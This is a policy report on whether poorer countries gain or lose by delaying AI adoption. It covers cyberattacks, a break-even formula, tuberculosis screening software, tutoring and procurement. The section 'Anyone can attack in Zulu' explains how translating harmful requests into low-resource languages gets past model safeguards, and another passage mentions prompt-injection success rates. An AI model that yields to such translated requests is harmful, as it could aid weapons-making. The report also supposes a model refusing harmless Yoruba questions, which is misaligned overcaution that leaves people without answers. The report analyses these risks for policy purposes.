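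The damage seems to have been smaller than many feared. The internet company Cloudflare saw millions of attempts, according to TechCentral's *PHP flaws trigger global scramble as hackers pounce* (2026), but most attempts fail. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes the situation in late October. But a careful intruder may stay hidden for months, especially on a server nobody monitors.

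A server without security updates also endangers people in other countries, because attackers can use it to launch attacks there. In October 2016, hackers took over large numbers of poorly secured cameras and routers, many of them in Brazil and Viet Nam, and used such devices to make Twitter and Netflix unreachable for many Americans. Rich countries therefore have a selfish reason to help poorer ones install updates.

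### Do fewer computers mean less danger?

Attackers can disrupt less in a country that does more of its work by hand. Suppose an attack disables clinics' electronic records. In one country, 90 of every 100 clinics use electronic records and take five days to set up a paper system, so they lose 450 clinic-days. In another, 20 of every 100 use them, and those 20 still have their paper forms and return to paper in a day, so they lose 20 clinic-days.

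Ukraine benefited from a manual fallback in December 2015, when hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers. Workers drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand, and restored power within about six hours. A more automated grid with fewer workers nearby might have taken longer to restore.

A country can use little AI and still depend heavily on computers, which leaves it exposed to cyberattacks. Kenya has a low rate of AI use, but it puts thousands of government services on one website, eCitizen, and many Kenyans pay for nearly everything through M-PESA. In July 2023 a cyberattack made eCitizen unavailable, and people also had trouble paying with M-PESA.

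Having few systems also protects a country less if most of them are weak. Namibia hosts only about 1,425 websites, but up to 1,310 of them, or 92%, could have been vulnerable to the PHP flaws, according to *PHP flaw threatens 92% of Namibian websites* (van der Walt, 2026). This is an upper limit, and attackers may not have been able to enter all of these sites. Still, one person who looks after 50 government sites may need days to repair them all.

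Keeping clinics on paper to protect them from hackers would do more harm than good, because computers prevent mistakes every day, as Penda's electronic reminders did in Nairobi. A ministry can get most of the protection without giving up computers by keeping paper forms in reserve and practising with them once a year. Late adopters have an advantage here because their staff still remember how to work on paper, though this advantage fades as those people retire.

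### Anyone can attack in Zulu

People can exploit a weakness in a low-resource language without speaking it. An attacker in Chicago can translate a request into Zulu with a free tool, send it to a model, and translate the answer back. He can also try several languages, since only one has to work. In Yong, Menghini and Bach's test of GPT-4, Zulu alone worked about 53% of the time, and trying a handful of languages raised this to 79%.

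This gives early adopters a reason to fix safeguards in languages that few of their citizens speak. A developer that wants to stop people from using its model to make a pathogen has to stop them in every language the model can process. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, the automated audit of the model's conduct does not cover behaviour that depends on language.

The method has limits. Models often misunderstand requests in these languages, and garbled instructions for making a nerve agent are of little use. Developers also add separate filters for the most dangerous subjects, which may catch a request that the model itself would have answered. Both protections could weaken, because models give clearer instructions as their language skills improve, and people who run an open-weight model can leave out the filters.

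Self-interest also gives early adopters little reason to provide what late adopters need most, such as reliable answers in their own languages. If a model gives a mother a wrong answer in Yoruba about whether two medicines are safe together, nobody in Chicago is harmed. A developer could even protect people in Chicago by making the model refuse any question in Yoruba that looks slightly risky, which would leave the mother with no answer.

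## When does waiting make a country safer?

Waiting can spare people some of the harm from their own use of AI, but it can't protect a country from foreign hackers or engineered pathogens. It reduces harm only if improvements in the models lower the risk by more than the country's disadvantages, such as limited testing in its languages, raise it. A simple formula gives the adoption lag at which these two effects are equal.

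### The break-even lag

Suppose that the risk per use in early adopters falls at a steady rate, k, as better models come out. Suppose also that a late adopter's risk is always m times the risk in an early adopter that uses the best model at the same date. If the late adopter starts L years after the early adopter did:

late adopter's risk at its start = m × early adopter's risk at its start × e^(−kL)

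The late adopter starts out safer than the early adopter did once m × e^(−kL) drops below 1, which means:

L > ln(m) ÷ k

OpenAI's models give a rough value for k. In the tests by Akinode and colleagues, the harmful-response rate in English fell from 39.9% for GPT-3.5 to 5.8% for GPT-5.2, about three years later:

k = ln(39.9 ÷ 5.8) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.64

At that pace, the risk falls by 47% a year. GPT-5.2 gave harmful responses to 9.3% of the requests in African languages, so m is 9.3 ÷ 5.8, or about 1.6, and the break-even lag is about nine months. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate in those languages was 32.6%, so m is about 5.6 and the break-even lag is about 2.7 years.

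The Global South is a little over three years behind the North, so both groups pass the test. Haiku users only just pass, at 32.6% compared with 39.9% for English speakers using GPT-3.5. On the same-date comparison, both groups are worse off than an English speaker using GPT-5.2, and waiting longer won't change the ratio unless m falls. But the gap in percentage points does shrink. It is 3.5 points for GPT-5.2, and another three years at the same pace would cut it to about half a point.

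These rates are only a proxy for the risk per use, because they measure how often a model helps with a harmful request, and most people never send one.

### Adding the answers that miss the point

The calculation so far ignores off-target responses, which makes models that often misunderstand requests look safer than they are. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave harmful responses to 2.4% of the requests in African languages, the lowest rate of any model, but off-target responses to 44.0%.

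If both kinds of response count as failures, GPT-3.5 failed on 43.7% of the English requests and GPT-5.2 on 9.3%, so k drops to about 0.52. The break-even lags get longer:

| Model used in African languages | Harmful responses only | Harmful and off-target responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.7 years | 1.2 years |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4 years | 1.5 years |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 1.8 years | 2.8 years |
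| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | 3.1 years |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.7 years | 3.5 years |

The table assumes all five models came out at the same time as GPT-5.2, which is only roughly true. Even so, the table changes the answer for Haiku users, who start after a three-year lag with a model that fails on 56.6% of the requests. They are worse off than the first English speakers on ChatGPT were.

The combined measure also fits the formula better, because the formula assumes that m is constant. For harmful responses alone, the rate in the African languages divided by the rate in English rose from 0.95 with GPT-3.5 to 1.42 with GPT-4o and 1.60 with GPT-5.2, as the models began to understand more of what people asked. For all failures, the ratio barely changed, from 1.88 to 1.87 to 1.82, because OpenAI cut failures by 79% in both English and the African languages over three years.

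### If progress slows

Other values of k and m give these break-even lags, in years:

| Yearly fall in risk | m = 1.3 | m = 1.6 | m = 3 | m = 5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% (k = 0.2) | 1.3 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 8.6 |
| 47% (k = 0.64) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 63% (k = 1) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The pace of progress, k, matters most. Halving k doubles every lag in the table, and if k is zero, a country with m above 1 never breaks even. Doubling m adds about 13 months to the lag at the middle pace, whatever the starting value of m.

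The pace of improvement also depends on the danger. Attackers who had 15 tries at a prompt injection succeeded 83.2% of the time against Haiku 4.5 and 7.1% against its successor a year later, which makes k about 2.5. At that rate, even a country with an m of 5.6 breaks even in eight months. But Anthropic's models have stopped getting better at refusing plainly harmful requests, so k for that risk is currently close to zero and waiting doesn't help.

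Safety improvements in English can also fail to carry over to other languages. Between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, two open-weight models from Google, the harmful-response rate fell from 26.1% to 15.4% in English but rose from 15.6% to 16.6% in African languages. From Grok 4 to Grok 4.3, the rate fell from 23.1% to 17.9% in English but rose from 9.0% to 11.6% in African languages. The rises are small and could be due to chance, but a Hausa speaker who waited for either new model gained nothing from the English improvement.

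### Slow correction, heavy use and worse failures

Weak oversight lengthens the break-even lag, as a larger m does. If officials in a late-adopting country take twice as long to get a fault fixed, each fault does about twice the harm, and the lag grows by 13 months. Doubling use also doubles total harm and adds another 13 months. With both, people using GPT-5.2 in African languages would break even after 2.9 years instead of nine months.

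Rising capability works against k. If the harm done by an average failure grows at a rate g, the condition becomes:

L > ln(m) ÷ (k − g)

Suppose each failure does 50% more harm every year, as people move from chatbots to agents that can spend money. Then g is about 0.41, and the lag rises to two years for GPT-5.2 users and more than seven years for Haiku users. If the harm doubled every year, g would exceed k, and each later start would be riskier than the one before. Nobody has a good estimate of g. The harm per failure may also jump rather than grow smoothly, for example when a ministry first gives an agent access to its payment system.

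### Why breaking even is not a reason to wait

A country that passes the break-even point has not necessarily gained by waiting. If it had started earlier, it could have switched to each better model as it came out and still been using a 2028 model in 2028. By waiting, it avoids only the harm it would have suffered in the meantime, and it gives up the benefits of those years.

So a government has to ask whether another year of use would do more harm than good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each chatbot answer is worth $1 to the person asking, but 2% of answers are dangerous and each of those costs $100. The expected harm is $2 per answer, twice the benefit, so it makes sense to wait until the dangerous share falls to 1%, which takes about 13 months if k is 0.64. If each answer were worth $3, waiting would be a mistake because the benefit would exceed the expected harm from the first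 day.

### What delay costs tuberculosis patients

Tuberculosis made about 10.6 million people ill in 2025 and killed 1.1 million, according to WHO figures reported by 王 (2026) in *世卫：2025年全球结核病发病和死亡人数继续下降*. Doctors can cure it, but many patients have no symptoms for months and infect others. Software can pick out signs of the disease on a chest X-ray, and people with a suspicious X-ray then give a sputum sample for a laboratory test. WHO has recommended such software since 2021.

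Schwalb, Horton and colleagues (2025), in *Potential impact, costs, and benefits of population-wide screening interventions for tuberculosis*, simulated what would happen if Viet Nam screened every adult this way once a year for eight years. Deaths from TB between 2025 and 2050 fell from 273,000 to 99,000. If the benefit were spread evenly over the period, each year of delay would cost about 7,000 lives:

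(273,000 − 99,000) ÷ 25 ≈ 7,000

A three-year wait would lead to about 21,000 more deaths. The true figure could be less than half or nearly twice that, because estimates of deaths without screening range from 123,000 to 475,000. The simulation agrees reasonably well with a real trial in Viet Nam. It predicted that three years of sputum tests alone would cut the number of people with TB by 59%, and the trial, which used those tests, gave estimates of 42% and 68%, depending on the comparison.

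Most of this benefit comes from finding and treating patients, which the government could do without AI. When Schwalb and colleagues simulated sputum tests for every adult, with no X-rays, deaths fell almost as far, to 104,000. But TB care and screening would cost $2.8 billion over the 25 years instead of $1.5 billion. Deleger, Khatami and Jones found a similar trade-off in South Africa. Using the software first would cut screening costs by about 45%, but would miss about 13% of the patients that testing everyone's sputum would find.

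Radiologists could also read the X-rays, but lower-middle-income countries have too few of them, at 14 per million people according to the World Bank. A country of Viet Nam's size would have about 1,400 at that rate, and each would have to read more than 200 extra X-rays every working day. The software adds much less where human readers are available. *Artificial intelligence-assisted chest X-ray for tuberculosis case finding* cites an analysis from the Philippines in which the software found 1,197 more cases than human readers over ten years and prevented 55 more deaths.

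A government that could pay for one of the alternatives would therefore lose mostly money by refusing the software. If it couldn't pay for one, it might lose most of the 7,000 lives a year.

Screening also does harm, because some people without TB are treated with drugs that can damage the liver. In the simulation, about three people without TB started treatment for every patient found. *Trade-offs in diagnostic algorithm, population coverage, and duration of community screening* (Horton, Richards and colleagues, 2026) estimates that X-rays alone would wrongly flag about seven people for every patient. A doctor's check before treatment would avoid many of these mistakes.

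Waiting a few more years would do little to make X-ray software safer. It does one job, several products have passed independent WHO tests, and nobody can use it to write a scam. A ministry gives up less measured benefit by postponing a general assistant for clinicians, because the large trial in Nairobi found no clear benefit for patients. The same ministry can sensibly buy X-ray software now and put off agents.

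Health systems are slow to adopt AI even when nobody decides to wait. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that after medical AI matches doctors' performance in research, it often takes another three to five years to reach widespread use because of approvals, training and changes to clinics' routines. A ministry that deliberately waits three years before starting this process could face a total delay of six to eight years.

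### What delay costs pupils

For tutoring, the benefit is less certain. The World Bank describes a review of six studies in China, Ghana, Nigeria, Türkiye and the United States, in which 30 sessions with an AI tutor raised results by 0.12 standard deviations on average. The World Bank converts this to school years by assuming that pupils in poorer countries gain one standard deviation in about 4.7 years:

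0.12 × 4.7 ≈ 0.56 years of schooling

By this estimate, a pupil who finishes school before the tutor arrives misses about half a year of learning. The World Bank warns that small pilot studies like these may overstate the average effect.

A poor choice of AI tutor can be worse than a delay. In Türkiye, pupils who practised with a tutor that worked like ordinary ChatGPT did worse, once they lost access, than pupils who had never had it, probably because they had let it do the work. A version with safeguards against this largely avoided the problem. A school system could use a year's delay to find out which kind of tutor it is about to buy.

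### Waiting on paper

A government's decision to wait doesn't stop its staff from using AI. In a survey of 560 judicial workers in 96 countries, 44% had used AI tools in their work, but only 9% had received any guidance. In a World Bank survey, 17% of low- and lower-middle-income countries had formal guidelines on generative AI for civil servants. A court that hasn't officially adopted AI may already depend on free chatbots that nobody has tested in its language. In that case, the public bears much of the risk of early adoption, and the court learns nothing from it.

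What AI developers do during a delay also matters. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause in building stronger models. In its model, a company that moves its research computers to safety work during the pause learns how to make AI safer 2.16 times as fast as usual, while one that uses them only to serve customers learns half as fast as usual. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, and a health ministry doesn't do that kind of research. But a ministry can use a delay to reduce its own m, which passive waiting leaves unchanged.

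### Testing before buying

The quickest way to lower m is to choose a better model. For harmful responses in African languages, switching from Haiku 4.5 to GPT-5.2 cuts the break-even lag by almost two years, from 2.7 years to nine months.

A ministry can find out which model is better for less than $1,000. Akinode and colleagues paid $0.50 to translate each request and $0.20 for each label. To compare four models on 300 questions in Yoruba, with three native speakers labelling each answer, a ministry would pay:

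(300 × $0.50) + (300 × 4 × 3 × $0.20) = $870

The sum excludes the fees for using the models and the salary of whoever runs the test. Three hundred questions are enough to distinguish a 17% failure rate from a 57% one, but not to find a fault that appears once in 10,000 answers.

Tests of X-ray software show why a foreign result may not be enough. An Indian government assessment in clinics in Maharashtra found one product cheaper and more accurate than radiologists. In Nigeria, researchers took portable X-ray machines with AI to temporary health camps, where staff were already asking people about symptoms. The World Bank reports that the machines found only eight more cases and raised costs considerably. A Nigerian official who relied on the Indian result could have wasted a lot of money.

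### Sharing the work

Countries that share a language or a disease can share much of the cost of testing. Suppose Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda test ten models on 3,000 Swahili questions. At the same prices, translation costs $1,500 and three labels per answer cost $18,000, for a total of $19,500, or $6,500 per country. The African safety institute that Liz Orembo proposes could organise this. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* similarly argues that African countries should share the fixed costs of digital infrastructure.

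Researchers have tried pooled testing for TB software. *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (2026) tested seven products on X-rays from patients with a cough in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Viet Nam. A ministry in any of these countries can use the results to compare products without paying for seven trials of its own.

The seven countries could share the ranking of products, but each would need to set its own threshold for sputum testing. The software gives each X-ray a score, and a clinic tests patients who score above the threshold. If the threshold is too low, the laboratory fills up with healthy people's samples, and if it is too high, some people with tuberculosis go home untreated. *Expanding molecular diagnostic coverage for tuberculosis* (2024) found that the best threshold differed among the four countries it studied.

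### What to put in the contract

A buyer can ask for protections that the law doesn't provide. A Kenyan ministry, for example, could write New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents into a contract and broaden the definition of an incident to include a dangerous answer in Swahili.

Such a clause shortens only part of the delay. After the false murder tip in Philadelphia, a 72-hour rule would have cut the time Anthropic took to tell the police from nine days to three, but it would not have shortened the 72 days Anthropic took to notice the tip. To speed up detection, the contract would have to require the supplier to search its records for faults, or let the ministry search them.

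There is little published evidence on whether clauses like these reduce harm, and a small country may lack the bargaining power to get them. It has the most leverage before it signs. The World Bank describes how suppliers use free pilots, exclusive contracts and bundled features to make leaving expensive. It also notes that some governments' purchasing rules don't protect their right to the data they would need to switch. A ministry that can't switch suppliers has little use for an incident report, so the right to take its data elsewhere may matter more than the reporting deadline.

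### Starting small

A government can also start with a few sites and expand if the results are good. If it picks the sites well, it gets a large share of the benefit early. For example, TB spreads easily in crowded prisons, and staff and released prisoners carry it outside. *Comparative impacts and cost-effectiveness of tuberculosis systematic screening strategies in prisons* projects that yearly X-ray screening with AI in prisons alone would reduce new TB cases nationwide by 13.8% in Brazil, 11.9% in Colombia and 10.6% in Peru by 2035.

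The World Bank suggests that governments start introducing AI in the teams that already build digital services, because those teams can tell when a model's output is wrong. They also seem to gain the most. In British trials, technical staff with AI coding assistants reported saving 56 minutes a day, compared with 26 minutes for civil servants who used a general office assistant.

Starting small limits the damage from an unnoticed fault. Suppose an assistant gives dangerous advice in 1 visit in 100, each clinic sees 40 patients a day, and the ministry takes 90 days to discover the problem. By then, 360 patients will have received dangerous advice if ten clinics use the assistant, compared with 36,000 if a thousand do.

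But a small trial is slow to reveal rare faults. If the advice were dangerous once in 100,000 visits, ten clinics would see one case every 250 days on average, and the staff might well take it for an ordinary mistake. A thousand clinics would see one every two and a half days, so the ministry has to keep checking for faults after the trial expands.
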